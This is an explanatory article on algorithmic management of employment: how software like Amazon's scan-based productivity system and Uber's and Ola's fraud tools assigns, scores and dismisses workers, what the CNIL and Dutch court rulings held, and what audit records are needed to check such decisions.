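# Algorithmic management of employment and the independence of its audit trails

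## What algorithmic management is, and what an audit trail must show

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, whether by fixed rules or by artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a program that fills next week's shifts and a system that scores couriers' punctuality and closes their accounts when their scores drop. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing platforms direct drivers without conventional supervisors. The practice has since spread well beyond platforms, and European workers now report it most often in sectors such as transport, logistics, finance, health care and manufacturing.

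A worker who disputes a decision made this way often has to argue from records that the same software wrote. The subject therefore includes both how much human judgement goes into a decision and what evidence remains for someone who wants to check it.

### Older rules, newer software

Management by impersonal rules is much older than the computer. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) identifies two precursors. The first is bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber described it, in which officials apply formal rules without regard to the person. The second is F. W. Taylor's scientific management, which broke factory work into standard tasks and moved knowledge of the process from workers to managers. Call centres and outsourcing firms later built similar controls into their software. Digital systems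 can collect and process far more data than clerks could. They also tend to remove lower and middle managers, because software can apply the rules that Weber's bureaucracy needed a hierarchy of officials to apply.

Some of this software is rule-based, meaning that it follows if-then instructions written by a person, such as "if a worker clocks in more than ten minutes late three times in a month, send a warning." The same input gives the same output, and anyone who has the rule and the attendance data can work out the result by hand. Developers build a learning system by supplying past data, perhaps several years of shift records and resignations, and running a training procedure that adjusts the system's numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. The output is typically a probability or a score, and there may be no written rule behind it that a manager could read to the worker. Riso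 and colleagues describe rule-based systems as relatively easy to audit. Baiocco and colleagues warn that even the people who run a learning system may not know the specific rules it applies.

For an investigator to check a fixed rule, the employer must keep the inputs and the version of the rule in force that day. For a learned score, the employer must also keep the exact version of the trained model, because retraining can change the score that the same worker would receive. Even with these records, an investigator may reproduce the score without finding a reason for it.

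Software also varies in how much of a decision it makes. The term "automated decision system" covers any software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person. Baiocco and colleagues distinguish assistance, where managers decide with the help of an algorithm, from partial automation, where algorithms make some decisions and managers step in when necessary. In 2022, before companies began giving language models long tasks to carry out on their own, they dismissed full automation as science fiction.

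### One worker's file

Take a hypothetical picker, someone who collects ordered goods from warehouse shelves, and follow her personnel file from an ordinary shift to her dismissal.

Algorithmic management begins with assigning tasks. Riso and colleagues summarise a case study of two Swedish logistics companies where workers used to receive picking lists from managers and now get detailed instructions on handheld devices. A manager handing out the lists could keep a worker with a bad shoulder away from the heavy aisle. Each assignment now adds a task number, a worker number and a time of issue to the picker's file, but the file includes the bad shoulder only if someone has built a field for it.

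During the shift, the device records the time of each scan. A supervisor on the floor would have seen a pallet blocking the aisle, or the picker stopping to help a colleague who had fallen. In the file, either event appears as an eleven-minute gap between scans, identical to eleven minutes of idling.

At the end of the week, the software divides items by hours and compares the result with a target. The file now contains a figure, say 87 per cent, where a supervisor once wrote an appraisal, which could be fair or malicious. Somebody elsewhere chose the target and decided which minutes count as working time, but the file may not record those choices.

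The software compares the worker's figure of 87 with a threshold of 90 and produces a warning letter, whereas a supervisor could decide that one bad week deserved only an informal talk, or nothing. If the employer requires a manager's approval, the file also records the manager's name and the time they clicked to approve, which is weak evidence that they read anything first.

After the third warning, the system recommends dismissal or carries it out. On a platform, the equivalent is deactivation, the suspension or closure of the account through which a worker gets work. The file now holds weeks of scores, three warnings and a termination notice, all derived from the scan times. If the scanner dropped its connection in one corner of the building, that fault affects the scores, the warnings and the dismissal. The three warnings are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, because they all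 rest on the same measurement.

A remedy would be human review, in which a person with the information, time and authority to change the decision re-examines it. The laws of California and the European Union determine when an employer must provide this review. The file may not show whether a review took place. Baiocco and colleagues point out that without some transparency, it can be impossible to tell whether an algorithm or a human boss made a particular decision.

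### How many employers use it

The best-known employer figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in February 2025. The polling firm Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024 (Stan 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). Mid-level managers at 6,047 firms answered for workplaces of 20 or more people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Ipsos asked them about 15 uses of software, of which four were for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them.

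The table combines the rates in an OECD policy brief with two narrower ones. The figures for conversations appear in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. The figures for sanctions appear in Stan's article.

| Share of firms with software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
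|---|---|---|---|
| do at least one of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The top row makes Europe look much like America, but the bottom row shows that this similarity means little. The top row counts any firm with at least one tool, so a French company with a rota program counts the same as an American one that tracks speed, analyses phone calls and automates sanctions. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms typically had three to five. The OECD attributes the high overall rates to its broad definition, which includes merely collecting data about workers, and stresses that the tools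 need not use AI.

The OECD percentages are shares of firms using at least one tool, so they don't measure how many workers the software affects or how much it decides. The interviewers asked about software that partly or fully automates a task, so the 67 per cent for sanctions may include both firms whose software drafts a letter for a manager and firms whose software sends the letter by itself. Other surveys that Riso and colleagues compare show how much the results depend on the question. An EU survey of more than 41,000 establishments in 2024 asked about two narrower practices and found 9 per cent allocating tasks or hours automatically and 7 per cent monitoring performance or behaviour. Another survey, of some 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025, asked about automatic systems "with little or no human input". Twenty-four per cent said such a system set their working time or shifts, and 7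 per cent said it could cancel a shift because of their ratings. This survey comes closer than the OECD's to measuring whether a human being still decides, although it too depends on what workers can see.

The cause of the transatlantic gap in sanctions is also less certain than the figures. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation, but the OECD brief lists the law, the attitudes of firms and workers, and the strength of social dialogue as possible reasons why firms avoid the more intrusive tools. A survey taken once in six countries cannot separate these causes.

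### Arguments for and against

Human appraisal is a low standard for software to beat. Ratings reflect the rater nearly as much as the person rated, according to research cited in Observer's *The Legal and Ethical Minefield of A.I.-Driven Employee Surveillance* (2026). A program applies the same threshold to the supervisor's friend and to the worker he dislikes. If the employer publishes the target, workers also know it before the shift and can check their progress during it. About 60 per cent of the managers in the OECD survey said the tools improved their decisions, chiefly through more information and greater speed. However, they were judging their own decisions, and they disagreed about bias. American managers commonly believed the software reduced it, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

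Some workers may prefer an impersonal system too, particularly those who have had a capricious boss. One reason, from research on platform work that Baiocco and colleagues cite, is that some platforms control workers through the result of a job and leave them considerable freedom while they do it. The evidence that people want software to judge them is much weaker. In a 2023 Pew poll of Americans, which The Contrarian's *Your Boss Is a Piece of Software* reports, respondents rejected the idea of AI deciding whom to fire by 55 per cent to 14. Riso and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which workers put in less effort after praise from an algorithm than after identical praise from a human manager.

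Critics object first to the loss of context. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) describes the reduction of complex human attributes to standard metrics as a central concern. The Contrarian, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts the case of Stephen Normandin, who had delivered packages for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years with excellent ratings. In August 2020 he began to get predawn stops at locked apartment complexes and at delivery lockers that would not open. His ratings sank while he spent time on the company's support line, and weeks later he received a letter dismissing him for falling efficiency. By this account, his manager was not involved. This is a secondhand report of one man's case, but it illustrates well how a score can include a worker's delays without accounting for their cause.

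The other objection is that the worker has no one to ask. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, lists low transparency and dealing with a system instead of a human among the defining features of algorithmic management on platforms. Managers who use the tools reported similar problems in the OECD survey, where 28 per cent said accountability was unclear when a decision was wrong and 27 per cent could not follow the software's logic. In a union survey, mostly of workers in telecommunications and information technology, 34 per cent of respondents could not say whether their workplace used such tools, according to UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*.

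The argument for consistency has merit, but it depends on the data the rule uses. A rule that treats every eleven-minute gap alike is consistent but unfair to the picker who stopped to help. An employer who claims consistency should be able to prove it by producing the rule and records of what happened to other workers with the same score. A worker who claims that the system missed context needs some record of that context.

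### The vocabulary of records

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone who was not present reconstruct what happened, who did it and on what authority. The picker's scan times are a log, but an audit trail of her dismissal would also need the target in force that month, the name of the person who set it, the warnings with proof that they reached her, and whatever a reviewer looked at before approving the dismissal.

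Integrity means that the entries have not changed since the system wrote them. Completeness means that the system recorded every relevant event. A log can have either property without the other, and a log with both can still be wrong. For example, if the scanner's clock runs slow, the log will show the wrong times even if it is complete and unchanged.

A tamper-evident record lets people detect a later change, though it may not prevent one. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If someone alters one digit of one scan time, the file's new hash will not match the old one. The comparison works only if whoever altered the file cannot also replace the old hash. Engineers therefore link hashes into chains and give outsiders checkpoints, which are hashes of the whole log at one moment.

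A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the data and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. The signature is not evidence that the contents are true. An employer that signs its own log can rewrite the log and sign it again, so a signature protects the worker only if an earlier signed copy exists somewhere else.

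### Four questions to put to any record

If the software that issues the warnings also keeps the only record of the shift, one fault can corrupt both the decision and the evidence against it. A second writer is a party or component outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events, which an investigator can compare with the software's. For the picker, this might be the door-badge system, provided it does not take its times from the same software.

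The next question is who can change the record, both by permission and by technical ability. A company may forbid its managers to edit scan times while a database administrator, or an engineer at the software supplier, can still do so. It then matters whether the system keeps the old value alongside the new one and records who made the edit and when.

Who holds a copy matters most once a dispute has begun. An extract the employer prepares for a hearing contains whatever is in the database that day. If the picker had received her own scan times at the end of each shift, or if a regulator had kept a fingerprint of them, either could show any later change to the figures.

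Events that the system never records are the hardest to investigate. Every entry in a log may be authentic, yet the log may omit a blocked aisle, a supervisor telling a worker not to worry about the rate that night, or a colleague with the same score who got no letter. Hashes and signatures don't help because they protect only entries that exist. An investigator has to first establish from witnesses what happened on the warehouse floor during the shift, then check which of those events were logged.

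## How Amazon's productivity tracking led to dismissals

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a worker the company had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer explained that Amazon's software measures how fast each person works and issues warnings and dismissals for poor quality or low productivity by itself, "without input from supervisors." The letter was an unusually direct account of how an employer goes from measuring a worker to dismissing one. It became public in April 2019, when Lecher (2019) reported on it in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* for the technology news site The Verge.

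### From scans to a rate

*Employee monitoring* (CNIL, 2024) summarizes a decision by France's data protection authority and describes how Amazon measures its workers' performance. Workers carry scanners and use them to record each task as they do it, such as putting an item on a shelf or taking one off. Amazon's software stores every scan and calculates indicators of the worker's quality, productivity and inactivity.

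The productivity rate, in its simplest form, is items per hour, while "time off task" measures the gaps between scans. The Baltimore system generates an alert if a worker stops scanning for too long. Accumulated time off task can lead to warnings and eventually to dismissal.

Both figures depend on which minutes count as work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target is 100 items an hour and a packer works a ten-hour shift. She packs 100 items an hour except for 45 minutes when the conveyor stops, and finishes with 925 items. If the software divides by ten hours, her rate is 92.5 and she misses the target. If it leaves out the stoppage, it divides by 9.25 hours and her rate is 100. Unless someone enters the conveyor fault, the same 45 minutes may also appear as time off task, so one breakdown can hurt both her figures.

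Some work produces few scans even when nothing breaks. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the French case, lists moving bins, checking for process errors and training new employees among the tasks that scanners cannot fully monitor. A worker who spends an hour training a new employee therefore needs a separate record to explain the missing scans.

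### From a rate to a termination notice

The software then compares the worker's figures with a standard. Amazon evaluated its performance measures four times a year, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity* reported that Amazon also offered retraining to workers in the bottom 5 per cent who were missing the rate. Some workers will be in the bottom 5 per cent however fast everyone works, so an investigator checking a worker's ranking would need her colleagues' figures as well as her own.

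It isn't clear how much Amazon workers know about their productivity targets. The US Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon rarely tells workers exactly what their targets are. A labour-board judge found that employees at one Amazon facility can look up their own performance metrics at kiosks (NLRB Research). Both can be true, because a worker can see her rate without knowing what rate will bring a warning. Targets may also change. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes a system called ADAPT that ties scanner data to constantly shifting targets in Canadian warehouses and identifies workers for termination.

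The last step in Baltimore was an if-then rule with no learned score in it. According to the lawyer's letter, as quoted by NZ Herald, the system generated a termination notice when a worker had two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within a rolling 12 months. The software looks back 12 months from the current day instead of starting afresh each January. For example, if a worker received her first warning on 10 January 2018 and four more by the autumn, a sixth on 9 January 2019 would produce a termination notice. A sixth on 11 January would not, because the first would have lapsed.

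That count is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether each warning was deserved, and one mistaken warning out of six is enough to change the result.

Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore for inefficiency, roughly 10 per cent of the site's workforce according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. Amazon said that such dismissals had fallen over the previous two years, in Baltimore and elsewhere. The total shows that the rule had large consequences, but judging its accuracy would require knowing how many warnings the software generated, how many of them managers stopped, and what had slowed the workers down.

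### What a manager's override is worth

An Amazon spokesperson told CBS News that it was "absolutely not true" that software dismisses employees automatically. Managers, according to Amazon, can intervene. For example, KUOW reported that a manager who was satisfied with a worker's explanation could stop the system from sending a warning.

The denial and the lawyer's letter are partly compatible, because software can generate a termination notice that a manager then has to deliver. But they conflict on whether supervisors had any input, perhaps because of the letter's purpose. The worker had alleged that Amazon dismissed them for activity that labour law protects. If no supervisor had any input, no supervisor could have retaliated, so the letter's description helped Amazon's defence. The worker later withdrew the complaint, so the board had no occasion to test the lawyer's account.

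Managers' power to override warnings undermines that defence, because letting a warning through is then also a decision. A manager could stop warnings for favoured workers but let them through for a union supporter, and every figure in the supporter's file would still be accurate. To detect this, an investigator would need a record of every warning that managers stopped for any worker on the shift, with the manager's name and reason.

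An override's usefulness to an honest manager depends on what else the manager knows. In France, according to Wolters Kluwer, supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, working time and interruptions. All of this describes the scanning, so it doesn't distinguish a worker delayed by a blocked aisle from an idle one. A manager who consults nothing else can approve every warning for such a delay, stop them all, or decide according to which worker he likes better. The last option would bring back the favouritism that a uniform rule is supposed to prevent.

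Asking the worker is the useful part of the procedure KUOW describes, because it brings in information the scanner could not collect. It works best on the same day, since few people can explain an eleven-minute gap from three weeks ago, and the colleague who saw the blocked aisle may also have forgotten it by then. A maintenance ticket or a message to a supervisor would help if the manager looks for it.

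An employer can't prove that its overrides work by counting them. If managers stop no warnings, they may be approving everything unread, or the software may be right every time. A better test would compare a sample of warnings with maintenance records and witnesses' accounts to see whether managers had stopped the undeserved ones. Without something like this, we know that managers are allowed to intervene but little about what they do. European courts have since had to decide how much human involvement is enough, in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola.

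### Stephen Normandin's dismissal

Normandin's case, mentioned above as an example of lost context, comes from Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021). He drove for Amazon Flex, a service Amazon started in 2015, in which independent contractors deliver packages in their own cars. The Flex app rates drivers as Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, mostly on whether they collect packages on time, deliver them within a set window and follow customers' instructions. The system also decides which drivers to give more routes and which to deactivate.

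Normandin's ratings were good enough that Amazon asked if he would like to train other drivers. In August 2020, he began getting predawn deliveries to apartment complexes that were locked. The app's instructions were to leave packages at the main office, but that was closed too. He called the customer, then driver support, who couldn't reach the customer either. Around the same time, he found an Amazon locker that wouldn't open. After 30 minutes on the phone, support told him to return the packages to the delivery station, and his rating fell sharply. He called again to explain the fault and says he was told that Amazon would fix the problem.

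On 2 October Normandin woke at 3 a.m. and could not log in. He received an email saying that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that Amazon was ending his access. The Contrarian's 2026 retelling adds a manager who had no part in the decision, but Bloomberg's report mentions no such manager. As a contractor working through an app, Normandin may not have had a manager in the ordinary sense.

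Bloomberg did not publish his file, so the second column below is inferred from what Flex measures. The last column lists records that could have existed, whether or not anyone kept them.

| What happened, by Normandin's account | What the rating system probably recorded | What it probably left out | What could support him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates locked and office closed before dawn | Delivery late or not made | The obstacle, and his attempts to get round it | Phone records, support notes, the complex's opening hours |
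| Amazon locker would not open | Packages returned to the station | The fault, and support's instruction to return them | The locker's fault log, the record of the support call |
| Support promised to put the rating right | Possibly nothing | The promise | A recording or written note of the call |

The record of Normandin's 30-minute support call would have been the most useful evidence, because it could confirm when he reported the locker fault, what he said and what Amazon's staff told him to do. The locker's log could separately confirm the fault. Amazon presumably controlled both records, so Normandin had no independent copy of either. His phone company could show that he made a long call at the right time, but not what anyone said.

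In an article on automated dismissals, Harvard law student Bajgiran quotes the appeal in which Normandin wrote that he had never missed a block (a scheduled delivery shift) and always arrived early. Amazon could have checked both claims against its own attendance data.

The timing of the dismissal is also unexplained. Normandin told Bloomberg that his rating took six weeks to recover after the locker failed. If the trouble began in August, the rating recovered in mid-September at the earliest, yet he was dismissed on 2 October. Something new may have lowered it again within three weeks, the software may have counted the August deliveries twice, or he may have misremembered the recovery. A dated history of his rating, showing the deliveries behind each change, would have narrowed down the possible explanations. On 19 October he asked Amazon, copying in Jeff Bezos, for the specific details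 behind the decision.

His appeal had begun with an email from "Pavani G". When he sent more information, he received the same text again, signed "Bitan Banerjee". Messages from "Arnab", "Taylor F" and "Raquel" followed. On 28 October, "SYAM" refused to reinstate him, acknowledging that drivers have difficult days but saying "we have already taken this into account."

That sentence may have been true in a limited sense. Former employees told Bloomberg that Flex's engineers had tried to allow for traffic jams and problems getting into apartments, which the system cannot detect. But a general allowance for locked gates does not establish whether a particular gate was locked on a particular morning, and the refusal did not address the driver's own deliveries. If the app repeatedly sends one driver to gated complexes before dawn, he can use up an allowance that is generous for the average driver.

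An early error in Flex's software suggests why mistakes that affect a few drivers are harder to correct than those that affect many. The designers gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station. They fixed this after ratings plunged across the service, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. A broken locker lowers the ratings of only one or two drivers, so the company has little reason to notice unless someone reads their complaints.

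An Amazon spokeswoman called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said the company investigates all appeals. Amazon also told The Batch, for *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, that human managers review drivers flagged for poor performance and that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision. But former employees told Bloomberg that managers who became involved usually reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had their own performance standards to meet. One former support centre worker said that dozens of part-time seasonal staff with little training handled issues for millions of drivers.

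Bloomberg spoke to 15 drivers, four of whom believed Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, and to former staff, most of whom it did not name. This group is too small and selective to give an error rate, and Amazon is right that the cases are anecdotes. However, only Amazon had the data to provide better evidence. It could have published the share of appeals that succeeded, or given Normandin the reviewer's notes.

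On 1 October, Amazon emailed another driver, Neddra Lira in Texas, to say that her standing was great. The next day it emailed again to end her access for a breach of the terms of service, and on 28 October it rejected her appeal in a message signed "SYAM". Lira and Normandin lost their accounts on the same day and their appeals on the same day, and both refusals carried that name. This is consistent with Amazon handling appeals in batches, but two cases can't prove it, and the refusals could also have come from a busy reviewer named Syam. Drivers could pay $200 to take the dispute to arbitration, but few did.

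When a driver encounters a locked gate or a broken locker, the record is accurate but lacks context. With Flex's identity checks, the record itself can be wrong. According to Bajgiran, Amazon has required drivers since 2019 to upload photographs of themselves to deter account sharing, and drivers' forums contain complaints of failed matches after a haircut or in poor light. A reviewer would need to look at the original photograph, because an explanation of the driver's circumstances would not be enough.

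### The French decision on measurement and retention

Normandin could not see records that Amazon held. In France, the dispute was over whether Amazon should have been collecting and keeping such detailed records. CNIL investigated Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large warehouses in the country, after press reports and employee complaints. On 27 December 2023, it fined the company €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

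France's data protection regulator objected to three indicators. "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker storing items scanned one too soon after another, on the theory that haste causes mistakes. "Idle time" and "latency under ten minutes" recorded pauses in scanning. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. The table shows the regulator's decision and the court's ruling, which is taken from PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

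| Practice | Threshold, as the regulator described it | Regulator, 2023 | Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | Less than 1.25 seconds between scans | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Idle time | No scan for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Latency under ten minutes | No scan for one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the detailed data and indicators | 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |
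| Fine | | €32 million | €15 million |

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run warehouses with heavy constraints and demanding targets. It objected that measuring pauses so precisely could oblige a worker to justify any interruption, however short. This affects disputes as well as privacy, because once the software has marked a gap as idle, the worker has to prove an innocent explanation, often without any record of what was happening in the aisle or on the conveyor.

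The court looked at each indicator's purpose and limits. It reasoned that the fast-scan signal was meant to find storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it excluded pauses of up to ten minutes. CNIL described the latency indicator as covering any interruption between one and ten minutes, whereas PPC Land reports that the court considered only scanner activity immediately before and after scheduled breaks. The difference matters because the court relied on that narrow scope when it found the indicator lawful.

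Amazon had defended tracking idle time as a way to find and fix supply chain problems quickly, according to SecurityWeek. On this view, a ten-minute gap is primarily a sign that something may have gone wrong in the warehouse. In Baltimore, a long gap counted towards a warning for the worker. A gap in the scan data could come from a warehouse problem or from the worker, so a company that uses the data both to find problems and to discipline workers should at least check for a fault before it blames the worker.

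The court agreed with CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days to reassign, advise and evaluate workers or plan their work. It found serious negligence. CNIL had suggested that supervisors could use live data for immediate problems, and figures aggregated over a period such as a week for appraisal and training.

Weekly figures protect workers from minute-by-minute scrutiny, but they can also omit evidence a worker needs. The packer's weekly rate would include the 45-minute stoppage without showing when it happened. Under a warning rule like Baltimore's, which looked back 12 months, an employer that kept scans only briefly would still count warnings long after deleting the scans behind them. It could instead attach the relevant scans to each warning, give the worker a copy and delete the rest on schedule. The employer would then keep detailed records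 only where someone may dispute them, which is far less than keeping every worker's records for a month.

Footage from the warehouses' cameras could provide a second record of events and might show the blocked aisle. But the regulator also found that several users shared one account for the video software, with a weak password. This made it harder to establish who had viewed the images or done anything else in the software. Amazon did not contest this finding on appeal, or the finding that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly about the collection of their data.

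### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The December 2025 ruling is a better guide to French law than to Amazon's current practice, because the inspections behind the case date to November 2019, according to PPC Land. SecurityWeek reported that after the 2023 decision, Amazon said it would switch off the fast-scan signal and raise the threshold for an idle-time alert from 10 minutes to 30. The court has since found the 10-minute threshold lawful, so the ruling gives Amazon no reason to keep the longer one, though the company may have other reasons.

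The rule of two final warnings or six warnings in total at American warehouses comes from a 2018 letter and may no longer be current policy. The evidence about Flex is also old. When The Contrarian discussed dismissal by software in August 2026, its Amazon example was still Normandin's case from 2020.

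## How courts tested human involvement at Uber and Ola

Uber deactivated four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, after accusing them of fraud. The drivers asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said its employees had made the decisions. Amazon had said much the same about its warehouse managers, but the labour board never had to test that claim. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim for three of the four drivers.

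### The right to a human decision and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

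Article 15 gives people access to the data that a company holds about them. If the company makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. A platform that can show that a person made the decision therefore avoids the restrictions on automated decisions and usually the duty to explain its software, so drivers who mainly wanted an explanation had to argue about what Uber's staff did.

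Much depends on whether a decision was "solely" automated. In lecture slides, Zwenne (2022), a law professor at Leiden, quotes guidelines on this from the EU's data protection authorities. Under these, a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the result and considers other factors before deciding, but the person's involvement must be more than symbolic. A reviewer who sees only the software's score has no other factors to consider. The Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) published advice that, for government decisions, officials must also know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision.

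### Two reviewers and a fraud signal

WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that Uber's operational risk team used software to detect possible fraud, and that Uber deactivated a driver after two members of the team agreed unanimously. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the staff followed internal protocols. On paper, this procedure is more careful than anything Amazon described. The Amsterdam district court accepted it as human decision-making on 11 March 2021. Two weeks earlier, in a separate case that Zwenne also lists, the same court had treated Uber's fraud decisions as automated, but Uber had not appeared to defend that case.

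The appeal judges disagreed with the March ruling and found that the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of the drivers' barrister. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before it closed their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. According to an account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database, the reviewers worked in Krakow and gave the drivers no hearing.

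A driver's location data, like a picker's scan times, don't show the reason for a delay. Suppose a passenger asks to stop at a pharmacy, and the software flags the driver for taking a route twice as long as the shortest one. Two employees looking at the same data can confirm the detour but not the reason for it. Requiring two people to agree protects drivers against one careless or hostile reviewer, but it adds no information about the trip.

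The fourth driver lost. BDK Advokati reports that the court was not persuaded that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request for information. The judges evidently considered each driver's case separately, and they did not hold that every deactivation the risk team approved was automated.

### Proving that a person decided

Only Uber could try to prove whether anyone in Krakow had thought about a driver's case, because it employed the reviewers and ran the software they used. Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party who relies on a fact to prove it. In a later set of slides, Zwenne (2023) asks whether the appeal court partly reversed this burden in another of its rulings against Uber that day. Whatever the answer, in the deactivation case Uber had to substantiate its account of the review, and it failed to for three drivers.

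Uber's rule that two employees must agree showed what should have happened in general, but the court needed to know what had happened to particular drivers. Useful evidence would be a record made at the time of each review, showing when the employees opened the case, what they looked at, whether any of it came from outside the fraud software, and why they found the driver guilty.

Even a record like this needs careful reading. A reviewer who closed the case after 40 seconds is unlikely to have examined weeks of trips. But 40 minutes proves little, because the file may have been left open during lunch. The same problem arises when people approve the actions of AI agents. Written reasons are useful evidence if they mention something specific to the driver, but much less useful if the same paragraph appears in a hundred other files.

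Uber would also have written all of these records itself. Correspondence with the driver is better evidence because both sides hold a copy. Lawyers usually argue for a hearing before dismissal because it is fair, but a hearing also helps an honest company prove its case. If a driver mentions the pharmacy and the reviewer replies that the passenger denied asking for a stop, the exchange is strong evidence that someone considered the driver's explanation.

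### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The appeal court issued two other rulings the same day, on requests by Uber drivers and by drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a scholarly note on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) finds that the court granted most of the drivers' requests. The table draws on WageIndicator, the AI Incident Database and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*.

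| Case | What the drivers asked about | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, four deactivated drivers | How Uber decided that they had committed fraud | Uber had to explain its decisions to three of them |
| Uber, six British drivers | "Batched matching" of drivers with passengers, upfront pricing and average ratings | The court treated assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers as automated decisions |
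| Ola, British drivers | Fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and the allocation of rides | Ola had to explain how it used the scores and profiles, and disclose the profiles and performance tags it kept on drivers |

Ola's automatic deductions had already counted against it in the district court. When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver's pay. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the district court distinguished these penalties and deductions from Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and assignment of trips. The court thought the drivers had not proved that those other systems affected them significantly.

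This distinction favours the harms that are easiest to document. A driver can compare a deduction with the fare, but if the software quietly offers her worse rides, she can't point to a missing payment. To prove the loss, she would need to know which rides the software offered to other drivers nearby, and only the company has that data. The appeal court gave more weight to losses that accumulate. In a passage that the AI Incident Database quotes, the court described "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determine what drivers can earn.

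Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court found that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. BDK Advokati gives a narrower account of the deactivation case, saying that Uber had not argued that refusing the whole request was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. On that reading, a company might be able to withhold some details, such as the exact threshold that a fraudster could stay just below, if it explains the rest.

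The appeal court gave the companies two months to comply, with daily penalties if they did not. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers a proper explanation. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus another €4,000 a day, the drivers' union ADCU reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber replied that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts and that the court had confirmed this, according to *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023). Uber's reply and the finding against it can both be true, because a review by a person can be merely symbolic.

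### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on what the GDPR means, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

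The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to present an automated decision as a human one. Suppose a supplier's software gives each driver a fraud score from 0 to 100, and a platform employee closes every account with a score above 90. The employee formally makes the decision, but the score determines the result. A driver could now argue that the supplier's software had already made the decision. The court did not say how often the recipient of a score must follow it for this to apply. Records of cases where employees departed from the score would be useful evidence for either side.

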